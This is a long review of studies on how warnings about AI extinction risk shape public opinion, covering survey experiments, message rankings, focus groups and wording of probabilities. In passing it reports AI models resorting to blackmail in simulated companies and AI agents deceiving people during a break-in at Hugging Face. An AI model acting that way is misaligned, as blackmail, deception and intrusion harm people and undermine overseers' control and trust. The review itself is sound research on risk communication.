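Several pages of text might change people's views more than headlines do. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes how people see it, and found little or no effect. The researchers also gave 100 people a "Doomsday" packet to check that reading could change opinions at all in a single session.

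The packet contained seven or eight pages of excerpts from a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a *New York Times* article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's report on AI models that resorted to blackmail in simulated companies. Participants answered survey questions before and after reading, and Hou and colleagues analysed the change in answers among the 97 who passed a comprehension test. The last column of the table roughly compares them with the 337 people who read neutral articles about language models.

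| What people rated | Before the Doomsday packet | After | Change | Change after neutral articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How positive AI's impact on society is | 2.25 | 1.85 | −0.40 | +0.13 |
| How well testing can make AI safe | 2.17 | 1.85 | −0.32 | +0.22 |
| Whether humans may lose control of AI | 3.21 | 3.07 | −0.14 | −0.35 |
| Whether AI will replace human workers | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 | +0.01 |

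Readers of the Doomsday packet became more negative about AI's impact and about safety testing. The evidence for both changes was strong, and they look slightly larger when compared with the results for the neutral articles.

People seemed less worried about loss of control after reading about AI that might escape control, a result Hou and colleagues call inconclusive. The drop is probably due to a change in the statements people considered, from mild claims before the reading, such as that AI can influence opinions, to stronger ones afterwards, such as that humans may be unable to turn advanced AI off. Agreement fell in every group, but it fell less among Doomsday readers than among readers of the neutral articles, which suggests that the Doomsday packet did increase concern about control.

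Job replacement is the closest of these topics to an immediate risk, and views on it didn't change. Hou and colleagues calculated a Bayes factor showing that the results were about seven times as likely if the packet had no effect as if it had one of the size they considered plausible. This fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding, but it is a weak test of distraction. Hou and colleagues asked participants whether AI would match or replace human workers and whether people would prefer it to, not how much job losses worried them. The packet also mixed catastrophic risks with present ones, including Hinton's fear that AI could flood the internet with false information.

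Hou and colleagues chose alarming material partly because an earlier experiment suggested that articles about AI's risks could change people's views. In that experiment, run in May 2024, some Americans read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's risks and others read one on its benefits. Both articles covered everyday subjects such as jobs, healthcare, public safety and education. A control group read only a definition of AI.

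On a seven-point scale, the article about risks made people's expectations of AI's effects on these parts of life 0.80 points more negative, while the article about benefits made them only 0.40 points more positive. The article about risks also raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, while the article about benefits didn't reduce it. These estimates may be slightly inaccurate because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. Since the control group had no article to skip, the remaining groups may not have been fully comparable.

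The experiment shows that a full article about everyday harms can change opinions considerably. An editor who runs a story about extinction instead may therefore miss a chance to raise public concern about those harms, even if the extinction story does not reduce it. The experiment's questions and scales differ too much from Hoes and Gilardi's to estimate how much more concern the article about everyday harms would have raised.

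Much shorter warnings have much smaller effects. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, one group read a sentence listing dangers of AI, including that it "could spell the end of humanity", and another read a sentence about social progress. Support for developing AI was 55% in the first group, 59% in the second, and 58% among people who read neither. Pictures of menacing film robots made no difference.

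### Distraction among institutions

Many critics worried more about legislators, funders and the press than about ordinary readers. As Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the critics' argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, lets companies direct discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't yet exist. According to the argument, these effects distract from the harms of today's AI.

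Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for either step. They think the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the surge in investment and also caused much of the concern about existential risk. They note that Google search interest in AI ethics held steady or grew after the 2023 warnings, and that foundations kept funding organisations that work on present harms. In 2024 California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. The team isn't neutral, since one member, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.

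The California example is also out of date, because the state passed SB 53, its law on catastrophic risks from advanced AI, the following year. To show that the law was a distraction, though, critics would have to identify a measure against present harms that legislators neglected because of it. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, removing bias from training data may do little to reduce existential risk, so a funder who cares about both may have to choose.

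Arvind Narayanan co-wrote an argument in 2023 against making extinction a global priority. In a later response to Hoes and Gilardi's paper, which the commentary reproduces, he wrote that he "was wrong about the distraction argument" and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguishes the effect on individual opinions from the effect on the coalitions that lobby governments, and thinks neither fear has come true. He says that AI safety and AI ethics campaigners have often benefited from each other's work, even though they have generally been unwilling to cooperate.

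*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), however, cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues' argument that influential policy agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. The review accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against a simple distraction effect in individuals, but leaves open whether warnings affect funding and regulators' attention. A survey experiment can't settle that, because researchers would need to follow budgets, legislation and news coverage over several years and estimate what would have happened without the warnings.

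Concern about present harms could also distract from extinction risk. The commentary on Hoes and Gilardi's paper claims, without offering data, that disputes over AI ethics have made the word "safety" so unwelcome in the US administration that officials are reluctant to hear about existential risk. But one group in Hoes and Gilardi's study read only headlines about immediate risks, so their data could show whether such headlines make ordinary readers less concerned about extinction.

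## Which warnings move which people

Even if talk of extinction doesn't distract people from present harms, it may not get them to act on AI. Campaigners for tighter rules have tested which warnings would make people sign a petition or contact a politician, and some have concluded that they should lead with jobs and children instead.

### Extinction against five other themes

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 Americans. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

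They scored the messages with a technique called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each person answered 15 questions, and each question showed four of the 18 messages at random. The person picked the most compelling of the four and the least compelling. On average, each message came up about 3,500 times across the whole survey (1,063 × 15 × 4 / 18). A simple way to score a message is

*score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) / times shown*

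If people saw a message 3,500 times and picked it as most compelling 1,100 times and least compelling 700 times, it would score about 0.11. A score of zero means people picked the message as most compelling and least compelling equally often.

Messages about jobs scored highest. Messages about children also scored very well, and their scores varied least from one message to another. Weapons of mass destruction scored modestly, and existential risk came last. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's abstract states that it was the weakest theme in every group.

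MaxDiff prevents people from rating everything highly, which was a problem with the impact ratings in the headline experiments by Hoes and Gilardi. But MaxDiff scores are only relative. Each question produces one winner and one loser, so the scores average zero, and some theme has to come last even if all 18 messages would persuade people to sign a petition. The test therefore shows that messages about jobs beat messages about existential risk, but not whether existential-risk messages motivate people, have no effect or put them off.

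Three messages are also a small sample of the possible messages on a theme. One mental health message, in which AI was "a good therapist" until it made the speaker doubt reality, did so badly that it pulled the theme's average from zero to below zero. Better messages about existential risk might have scored higher too, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that theme generally mattered more than style.

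Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about existential risk, even though these weapons could also cause a catastrophe. So the size of the harm can't be the only thing that put people off. The messages about weapons of mass destruction did best among Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

### Compelling, persuasive and understood

Participants in the MaxDiff test judged which messages would move them, but nobody checked whether they later acted. Such judgements are of some use, since *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis, found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people think a message is and their attitudes, after correcting for measurement error. But that correlation could arise partly because easily impressed people rate most messages highly and also change their minds readily,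 so the highest-rated message may not persuade the most people.

How compelling people find an argument may be a poor guide to how much it changes their estimates of AI risk. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal 2024 survey by AI Impacts, which asked Americans for the probability that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantial disempowerment. Each person then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was and gave a new probability. One dummy argument claimed only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. People rated it the third most compelling, although it was the third worst at raising their estimates. Some may have meant that it was a convincing argument about music.

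Trippenbach and colleagues work on campaigns, so they wanted messages that lead to action. They come from the campaign agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI. They take the risk of extinction seriously themselves. They hope public pressure over jobs and children will lead to safety testing, audits and liability rules that would also reduce catastrophic risks, though they acknowledge that politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots.

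A message can move people to act even if they learn nothing about extinction from it. A parent might sign a petition after reading about children and chatbots without knowing whether experts put the chance of extinction at 1% or 50%. Someone who fully understood a warning about extinction might still decide that extinction was too unlikely to act on. People in the test weren't asked what they thought the messages meant, so the ranking is poor evidence of which ones they understood.

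### Why extinction might motivate people less

Trippenbach and colleagues propose three psychological barriers to warnings about extinction:

- People avoid reminders of their own death. According to terror management theory, such reminders make people defensive, so they dismiss the message and cling to what they already believe.
- People underestimate exponential growth. A forecast in which AI rapidly improves itself therefore seems unrealistic.
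- People engage more easily with information that they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

The paper tested none of these effects. Its abstract says the message test validates the findings, but a ranking can't show why extinction came last. The limitations section acknowledges that the paper has no direct experimental evidence of these effects for AI.

The success of messages about children fits the third barrier better than it fits the idea that people avoid reminders of death, because a parent can easily imagine losing a child. In focus groups, participants repeatedly brought up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who died by suicide after long involvement with chatbots. Participants didn't avoid these stories, although they too are reminders of death, if someone else's.

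A simpler explanation is that people may find a warning more compelling when they think the risk is more likely. Hoes and Gilardi's participants thought existential risks less likely than immediate ones. Someone who expects AI to take their job but not to kill everyone has a good reason to find the message about jobs more compelling, even if they aren't being defensive or struggling to grasp exponential growth. To separate these explanations, researchers could describe the same extinction risk with and without a reminder of the reader's own death, and ask readers how likely they think it is.

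Trippenbach and colleagues also used a survey of about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland to look for those who would be easiest to mobilise. They highlighted two groups that vote and take part in civic action more than most. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" use AI a lot and fear for their own jobs. "World Guardians" are older and better off, feel less personally exposed and worry more about future generations. World Guardians sound like a natural audience for extinction warnings, but the team doesn't report how either group ranked the 18 messages.

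### Tests in which the warnings worked

In other tests, warnings about extinction did change people's answers. Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* describes ten surveys of 50 people each, run in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants answered questions about extinction, read an article or watched a video about existential risk from AI, and answered the questions again. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised it more than articles did.

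The organisation also had people list likely causes of extinction before and after they read an article or watched a video. Depending on the article or video, between 26% and 64% moved AI up their list or added it. This measure exaggerates the effect because it counts people whose ranking of AI rose without subtracting those whose ranking fell. Even random changes to the lists would have counted as raised awareness. The average estimate doesn't have this problem, since decreases offset increases.

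Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-Risk in the News* reports a follow-up with 350 Americans in April 2023. Eliezer Yudkowsky's article in *Time*, which called for a shutdown of advanced AI development and predicted that everyone on Earth would otherwise die, raised the average estimate the most, by 11 percentage points. A milder article in the same magazine raised it by only about 4 points. These results suggest that people don't simply dismiss reminders of their own death.

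After reading an article in *The Economist*, 52% of people gave AI a more prominent place on their lists, compared with 48% after Yudkowsky's article and around 30% after items from Fox News. Each item had 50 readers, so the margin of error on each figure is about 13 or 14 points. The exact ranking is therefore unreliable, and the first two results are indistinguishable.

Opinions on policy also changed in Existential Risk Observatory's *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium*. The share of people who supported a six-month pause by AI labs rose from 24% to 39%, and the share who wanted the government to impose one if the labs didn't act rose from 22% to 35%.

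None of these surveys had a control group. People answered the same questions before and after an alarming article or video, all in one sitting, so some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. In a pilot study by Wilson, 52% of readers also became moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI after reading a three-minute article on superintelligence.

These results are compatible with the MaxDiff ranking. An article about extinction could raise a reader's estimate by 7 points and make a pause sound more sensible, even if a message about jobs would be more likely to make that reader write to a politician. The formats also differ, since a full article has room to explain how AI might get out of control and a one-sentence message doesn't.

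A randomised experiment gives better evidence. In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, the Oxford graduate Johanna describes a master's project with 1,200 Americans. One group was a control, and each of the others read a different article saying that future AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or by getting out of control. One article was frightening, one was hopeful about efforts to reduce the danger, and one moved from fear to hope.

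The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. Of its readers, 9% rated existential risk from AI "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group, and the share who rated it "extremely low" was a third of the control group's. Readers also found this article less credible, which reduced its effect. It increased support for a six-month pause the most.

All three articles raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences were not statistically significant, so the results do not show that hope works better than fear. Johanna's analysis suggests that people's belief that regulation would be effective mattered at least as much as their fear. She cautions that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. She also used only one article for each tone, so some other feature of the text could explain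 its results.

In the AI Impacts survey, single arguments had much weaker effects. After reading one, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points. Arguments about human misuse and ordinary processes getting out of hand were generally more effective than arguments about AI systems as rivals to humanity. In an earlier round, the researchers listed counterarguments below each argument, and three times as many people lowered their estimates as raised them (21 against 7). The researchers think the counterarguments caused this.

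### When a catastrophe became easier to believe

In the summer of 2026, the firm Engagious tested longer scripts with focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial as they listened to show their reactions. The July script based its case for worrying about catastrophe on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

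By the August sessions, the full details of the Hugging Face break-in were public. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the break-in, including the AI agents' deception. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Conservatives who had seen warnings of catastrophe as speculation now took them seriously.

This fits the idea that people respond to concrete events, and it suggests that the October 2025 ranking may be out of date. But focus groups are small, and Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time. For example, it acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it argued that AI was "dehumanizing" instead of arguing that it makes people dumber. Any of these changes could have made the rest of the script more persuasive.

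Even in July, participants had supported all six policies in the script, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives preferred specific measures, such as a "kill switch" for AI in a crisis, to regulation in general. A campaign for such measures may therefore not need to convince anyone that AI could kill billions of people.

The Observatory's tracking surveys, which ask people to list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years, also suggest that more people now see AI as a possible cause. The share who mention AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12%, 15% and then 24% in December 2025. Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that the share had reached 34% in a survey taken after the summer of 2026. The last two surveys had 300 people each, so a ten-point rise is unlikely to be chance.

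"Aware" is a misleading label, because someone who knows the arguments about AI but considers nuclear war, pandemics and climate change more likely would count as unaware. The samples also came from Prolific without any weighting, and the Existential Risk Observatory itself doesn't think the 34% means much on its own. In its *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, it considered majority support for rules aimed specifically at extinction still unlikely.

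### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He talked for 13 minutes, then the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares surveyed attendees before and after the event for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. They could match both sets of answers for 89 of the roughly 180 attendees.

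The survey asked how likely AI was to cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change. People chose from seven ranges, and these figures are the midpoints of the 40–60% and 60–80% ranges, so a few people moving up one range were enough to shift the median by 20 points. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer.

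| How familiar people said they had been with the topic | Number | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderately | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

One further person had heard nothing about the topic.

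The newcomers moved most, as one would expect if the arguments were new to them, and their confidence in their own estimates also rose the most. The results for the self-described experts are harder to interpret, because the 20% who moved down were only two people. If each had been equally likely to move up or down, both would have moved down a quarter of the time. Chance is a less likely explanation for why none of the ten experts moved up. If they had been as likely to move up as everyone else, there would have been only about a 1% chance that none did. They may have heard Soares's arguments before.

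Kestin and Soares asked about prior familiarity only after the event. People who had just changed their minds might have underestimated how much they had known beforehand, which would make newcomers look more persuadable than they were.

The audience was also unusual. They had chosen to spend an evening at a talk with an alarming title, and 93% of them already agreed with the 2023 extinction statement. Their median estimate before the talk was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar AI Impacts question, which did not assume unimpeded development. Forty people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have skipped the second because they disliked the talk.

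Without a control group, nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the arguments. Random changes would have gone both ways, so they can't account for 29 people moving up and only 6 moving down. Politeness could explain some of the rise, since the audience had just spent an hour with a speaker whose own answer was obvious. Soares also helped to evaluate his own talk. A stronger study would randomly assign volunteers to hear either this talk or one on another subject, then ask both groups again a month later.

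A debate with equal time for both sides had a different result. In Toronto in June 2023, Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued against Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell that AI research and development poses an existential threat. According to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, 67% of the audience agreed with the motion beforehand. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* records a three-point swing against the motion. That is a small change in another self-selected audience, but it suggests the Harvard result may depend on who was there to argue back.

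### Beliefs about the end of the world

Listeners also differ in what they already believe about how the world will end. Billet, White and colleagues (2026), in *End of world beliefs are common, diverse*, studied these beliefs in six pilot studies with 2,079 people and a preregistered study of 1,409 Americans, including Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and nonreligious people. Nearly a third of this main sample expected the world to end in their lifetime. The researchers recruited for religious diversity, so that share may not hold for the whole country.

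Participants in the main study first described their beliefs. They then read about one of five kinds of global risk, assigned at random: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological, which included unregulated AI. They rated how severe the risk was, how much harm from it they could tolerate, and whether they would support extreme action against it, such as martial law or spending a huge part of the national budget. The table combines the accounts in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, Petrova (2026) and DW's interview with Billet.

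| Dimension of belief | What it measures | How it relates to global risks |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness | How soon the end will come | People who think it is near see risks as more severe and support more extreme action |
| Human cause | Whether humans will bring it about | Believers see risks as more severe and support more extreme action |
| Divine cause | Whether God or another supernatural force will bring it about | Believers are less willing to support extreme action |
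| Personal control | How much influence a person feels they have over it | People who feel they have a role, and expect a utopia afterwards, can better tolerate threats |
| Emotional valence | Whether the end will ultimately be good or bad | People who view it positively tolerate more risk but also support more extreme action |

The last result puzzled the researchers, who might have expected people who welcome the end to do nothing. Perhaps some of these people see drastic action as part of the struggle before a better world.

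Belief in a human cause and belief in a divine cause are separate dimensions, so a person can hold both. Most religious and most nonreligious participants thought humans would play a part in the fate of the species. Evangelical Protestants and Muslims scored highest on belief in a divine cause and were also more likely to view the end positively.

These differences could explain why the same warning affects people so differently. Someone who thinks the end is near and that humans are bringing it about will probably hear the 2023 extinction statement as an urgent task, because humans can stop what they are causing. Someone who thinks God has already decided how the world ends might consider it pointless to try to prevent extinction, or might not believe that a machine could cause it. Both could give the same answer to a pollster who asks whether humanity is in danger.

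According to PsyPost, the researcher Lifshin found in five studies that people who firmly believed in an immortal soul accepted end-of-the-world scenarios more readily than others did. Extinction is presumably less frightening to someone who doesn't expect death to be final.

But Billet and colleagues didn't show anyone a warning, so this account of how people hear one is an inference. Their data are correlations, and only about 280 people would have been assigned to technological risks. The patterns persisted when they controlled for neuroticism, political conservatism, conspiratorial thinking and religious fundamentalism, but some other difference between the groups could still be responsible. Religious listeners also may not be resigned. *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity* describes the evidence on end-times beliefs and climate attitudes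 as mixed, and cites a study in which young evangelicals saw the apocalypse as a chance for renewal.

Resignation can be secular too. Billet thinks that dread of a climate apocalypse saps young people's motivation to act, and a warning that AI will almost certainly kill everyone could have the same effect. Complete fatalism is probably uncommon, judging by Coleman and colleagues' American survey. Johanna's results suggest that for people who are close to giving up, a believable remedy may matter more than a more frightening description of the danger. The 2023 statement doesn't offer such a remedy.

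## Words, numbers and comparisons for showing levels of risk

A warning can make people more concerned without conveying how likely the outcome is or how bad it would be. Researchers have tested several ways of communicating both, though mostly for climate change, medicines, floods and storms rather than AI.

### Words for probability

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, gives probability words fixed meanings. "Very likely" means more than 90%, "likely" more than 66%, "unlikely" less than 33% and "very unlikely" less than 10%, according to Shaping Tomorrow's World's *Communicating about Uncertainty in Climate Change, Part II*.

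Readers often don't give probability words their official meanings. For *Improving Communication of Uncertainty*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked people to read sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and put a number on each probability word. The answers differed significantly from the official meanings, even among people who had the official list. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* describes a later study by Budescu and other colleagues in 24 countries and 17 languages. Of about 10,000 people, only 27% interpreted the words as the IPCC intended, according to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*. The figure rose to 40% when the researchers supplied the numbers.

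People tended to underestimate high probabilities and overestimate low ones. According to Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014), the public's average reading of "very unlikely" was 41%. If people read warnings about AI this way, some who hear that extinction is "very unlikely" will think it more probable than 30%, the median required likelihood in Coleman and colleagues' American survey. The average may exaggerate the problem, though, because a few people who took "very unlikely" to mean something probable would have pulled it up. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* notes that people sometimes reverse the order of the terms.

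Where the number appears affects how well people understand it. The same guidance concludes that a separate conversion table helps only slightly, and that people understand "20% chance (unlikely)" better than "unlikely (20% chance)". Budescu (2016) also advises climate scientists to narrow the range where the evidence allows, for example to "likely (65%–75%)".

Health research has produced similar findings. The review *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* found that people took "rare" to mean a 10% risk on average, with wide variation. *Words or numbers?*, a meta-analysis of leaflets about medicines, found that people who read about side effects in words rated them 0.8 to 1.4 points more likely than people who read numbers did.

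Institutions also define the same words differently. "Likely" means 66–100% to the IPCC and 60–90% to NATO, according to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*. UK intelligence analysts use it for about 55–75%, according to the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) report in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* that researchers have tested only a few of these official vocabularies.

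None of these experiments used warnings about AI. The results would apply to such warnings only if people read "unlikely" much the same way whether it describes extinction or a heatwave, and some evidence suggests they wouldn't. In an experiment on rising seas, people took the same words to mean a higher probability when the rise would make an island disappear than when high cliffs protected it. Experts would also need a probability range they could defend, which is harder to produce for AI than for the climate.

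Verbal scales are also too coarse for small chances of extinction. The lowest term on the UK scale, "remote chance", covers everything from just above zero to about 5%. The tournament's AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 3%, and its superforecasters put it at 0.38%. Both groups could have called this a "remote chance", which would have hidden the eightfold difference between their estimates.

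### Percentages and frequencies

Writers can express a risk as a percentage or as a frequency, such as 1 in 100. Risks written as "1 in X" are easy to misread because a larger X means a smaller risk. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier research in which more people misjudged which of two risks was higher when the risks were in this form than when they had the same denominator. For example, 1 in 500 is easier to compare with 5 in 500 than with the equivalent 1 in 100.

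Sutherland and colleagues made this change between two experiments on flood risk, and it had no obvious benefit. In the first experiment, people who saw a standard chart averaged 7.60 out of 18 on questions comparing risks. In the second, where all the frequencies were out of 500, the groups that saw the two most similar charts averaged 7.60 and 7.84. This is weak evidence, because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to one form or the other. Both experiments also showed percentages beside the frequencies, so people could have ignored the frequencies.

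Very small chances are easy to misstate as percentages. A government paper on how the UK assesses national risks, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), excludes risks with "less than a 1 in 100,000 chance (0.00001 %)". The correct percentage is 0.001%. The printed one equals 1 in 10 million, so an official who relied on it would use a cut-off a hundred times too low. Because the paper gives both forms, a careful reader can spot the mistake.

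The closest test on AI is the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, in which the public's estimates fell sharply after a switch from percentages to odds. But it measured people's own estimates, not how they interpreted other people's.

Frequencies may also work less well for extinction than for medicines. "Side effects in 5 of 100 patients" describes a hundred real people. There is only one humanity, so someone who hears of "a 1 in 100 chance of human extinction" may picture one person in a hundred dying. The correct interpretation is that everybody dies in one of a hundred possible futures, and a speaker who prefers frequencies could phrase it that way.

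### Comparisons with familiar risks

A comparison can show how likely something is without suggesting how bad it would be. For example, a probability of about 2% can be compared to the chance of drawing the ace of spades from a shuffled pack (1 in 52), which is a harmless event. The 2023 extinction statement's comparison with pandemics and nuclear war was more ambiguous, and readers interpreted it in different ways.

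Two studies suggest that comparisons can change people's answers about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute used a list of rare events, and Coleman and colleagues used a question about a city. Neither study showed that the new answers were more accurate.

Choosing a fair comparison is also hard when nobody knows the true risk. A doctor can look up how often an operation goes wrong and find an everyday risk of similar size. For extinction from AI, there is no such record, so anyone who compares it to a lightning strike, or to Russian roulette, where the chance of death is 1 in 6, takes a side on how large the risk is. A comparison can help people understand an estimate, but it can't make the estimate more reliable.

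It is safer to compare AI with other dangers that could do as much harm over the same period. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progressed rapidly, and a 15% chance of a catastrophe on that scale from any cause. The institute also calculated AI's share of the total risk for each expert. The median share was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress.

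These shares depend partly on which catastrophes experts attribute to AI. Some thought AI would play a part in almost any future catastrophe, while others treated dangers such as pandemics as largely separate from AI.

Breaking a risk into parts can mislead people too. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* reports six experiments on outcomes that could happen in several ways. People who learn the probability of each way tend to judge the outcome less likely, partly because a few of them give very low answers. Suppose a speaker says that AI could cause a catastrophe through a biological attack (2%), a war (2%) or loss of control (1%), and that only one of these would happen. The total is 5%, but some listeners may remember only that each number was tiny. The experiments suggest that making the total easy to see helps.

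### Likelihood and severity on separate scales

Risk managers often use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and impact along the other. Sutherland and colleagues tested matrices in two randomised experiments with 2,699 people in the UK. Participants answered questions about unnamed flood risks, such as which of two risks a council had reduced more.

The first experiment compared three grids with a short paragraph of text. Only one grid, whose cells grew larger towards the severe and likely end, clearly beat the text, and it raised the average score from 7.21 to just 7.75 out of 18. Because the text also gave likelihood and impact separately, the experiment tested whether it helps to draw the two scales, not whether it helps to separate them.

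Each level on the scales stood for a risk five times greater than the level below, but the usual labels of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 don't show this. When the researchers used the labels 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead in the second experiment, the average score rose from 7.61 to 10.39. The new labels made it easy to answer questions about how many times more likely one risk was than another, but the improvement remained when the researchers left those questions out.

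A similar chart for AI would need almost ten more fivefold steps, because extinction would kill 8 million times as many people as a disaster that killed 1,000. The flood result would apply to AI only if people could cope with a scale about three times as long and accepted that extinction differs from other disasters only in its death toll. Anyone who agrees with Parfit would object to the second condition.

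Even professionals don't always keep likelihood and severity separate. In *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications* (2024), Liefgreen, Jenkins and colleagues gave 363 weather forecasters and scientists in Southeast Asia the numerical probability of an event's impact and asked them to choose a warning on a matrix. Overall, participants chose higher likelihood categories for severe impacts than for minor ones with the same stated probability. In the main study, this effect was clear in Indonesia and Vietnam but not in Malaysia or the Philippines. In all four countries, though, the more severe participants rated an impact, the more likely they tended to rate it.

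Liefgreen and colleagues suggest that forecasters tend to choose higher categories because underestimating a deadly storm does more harm than overestimating it. AI researchers might inflate their estimates of extinction risk for the same reason, but we can't tell from this study whether they do.

### How official documents grade AI risks

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (February 2024) treats catastrophic and existential risks separately. It uses five levels of impact from the UK government's National Risk Register, ranging from "minor" (1 to 8 deaths) to "catastrophic" (more than 1,000 deaths, more than 2,000 casualties or tens of billions of pounds of damage).

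The committee is inconsistent about how these criteria combine. Its summary describes catastrophic risks as "above 1000 UK deaths and tens of billions in financial damages", while its chapter on risk uses "and/or". A cyberattack that cost £20 billion but killed nobody would therefore be catastrophic under the chapter's wording but not the summary's.

Existential risk has no threshold. The summary calls it "a global threat to human life", and the chapter mentions estimates of 2 to 5 billion deaths in a nuclear war and more than 7 billion in a biological extinction. But the chapter's main scenario is a gradual loss of human control, which wouldn't necessarily kill anyone. A disaster that killed 1,001 people and one that killed 10 million would presumably both count as catastrophic.

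The chapter uses several of the terms on the UK intelligence scale but attaches no numbers to them. The UK government says analysts have used some version of the scale since the early 2000s. The table shows what the committee's words would mean on the current version.

| Risk and period | The committee's words | Chance that it happens, on the intelligence scale |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic, within three years | "Not likely" | About 25–35%, if this means "unlikely" |
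| Existential, within three years | "Almost certain" not to occur | Up to about 5% |
| Existential, within ten years | "Highly likely" not to occur | About 10–20% |
| Existential, no deadline | "Remote chance" | Up to about 5% |

The last two rows contradict each other, because an event can't be more likely to happen within ten years than to happen at all. The committee was probably using the words in their everyday sense. It almost certainly didn't mean a 10–20% chance of an existential catastrophe within a decade, since it also called concerns about existential risk "exaggerated". But an official trained on the intelligence scale could read the report as far more alarming than the committee intended.

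People summarising the report soon blurred its levels of risk. In *Large language models and generative AI*, Whittaker quotes the committee's chair warning against missing opportunities out of caution about "far-off and improbable risks", a phrase that doesn't distinguish catastrophic risks from existential ones. *Large Language Models and Generative AI* (Kamall, 2024) excerpts a House of Lords debate from that November in which the threshold became "about 1,000 UK deaths", which makes a minimum sound like an estimate.

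In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the most authoritative recent assessment, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe loss of control as a risk with "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity" and do not grade that likelihood. They write that some experts consider outcomes as severe as human extinction plausible, while others consider them implausible. They attribute the disagreement to different expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave and where people will deploy it.

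This wording separates loss of control from its possible outcomes, which range up to extinction. It also explains why experts disagree, which the Lords committee did only briefly. But a reader can't tell whether the experts who take the danger seriously put its probability at 0.1% or 30%. Bengio and colleagues also wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control. They used evidence published before December 2025, months before AI agents broke into Hugging Face.

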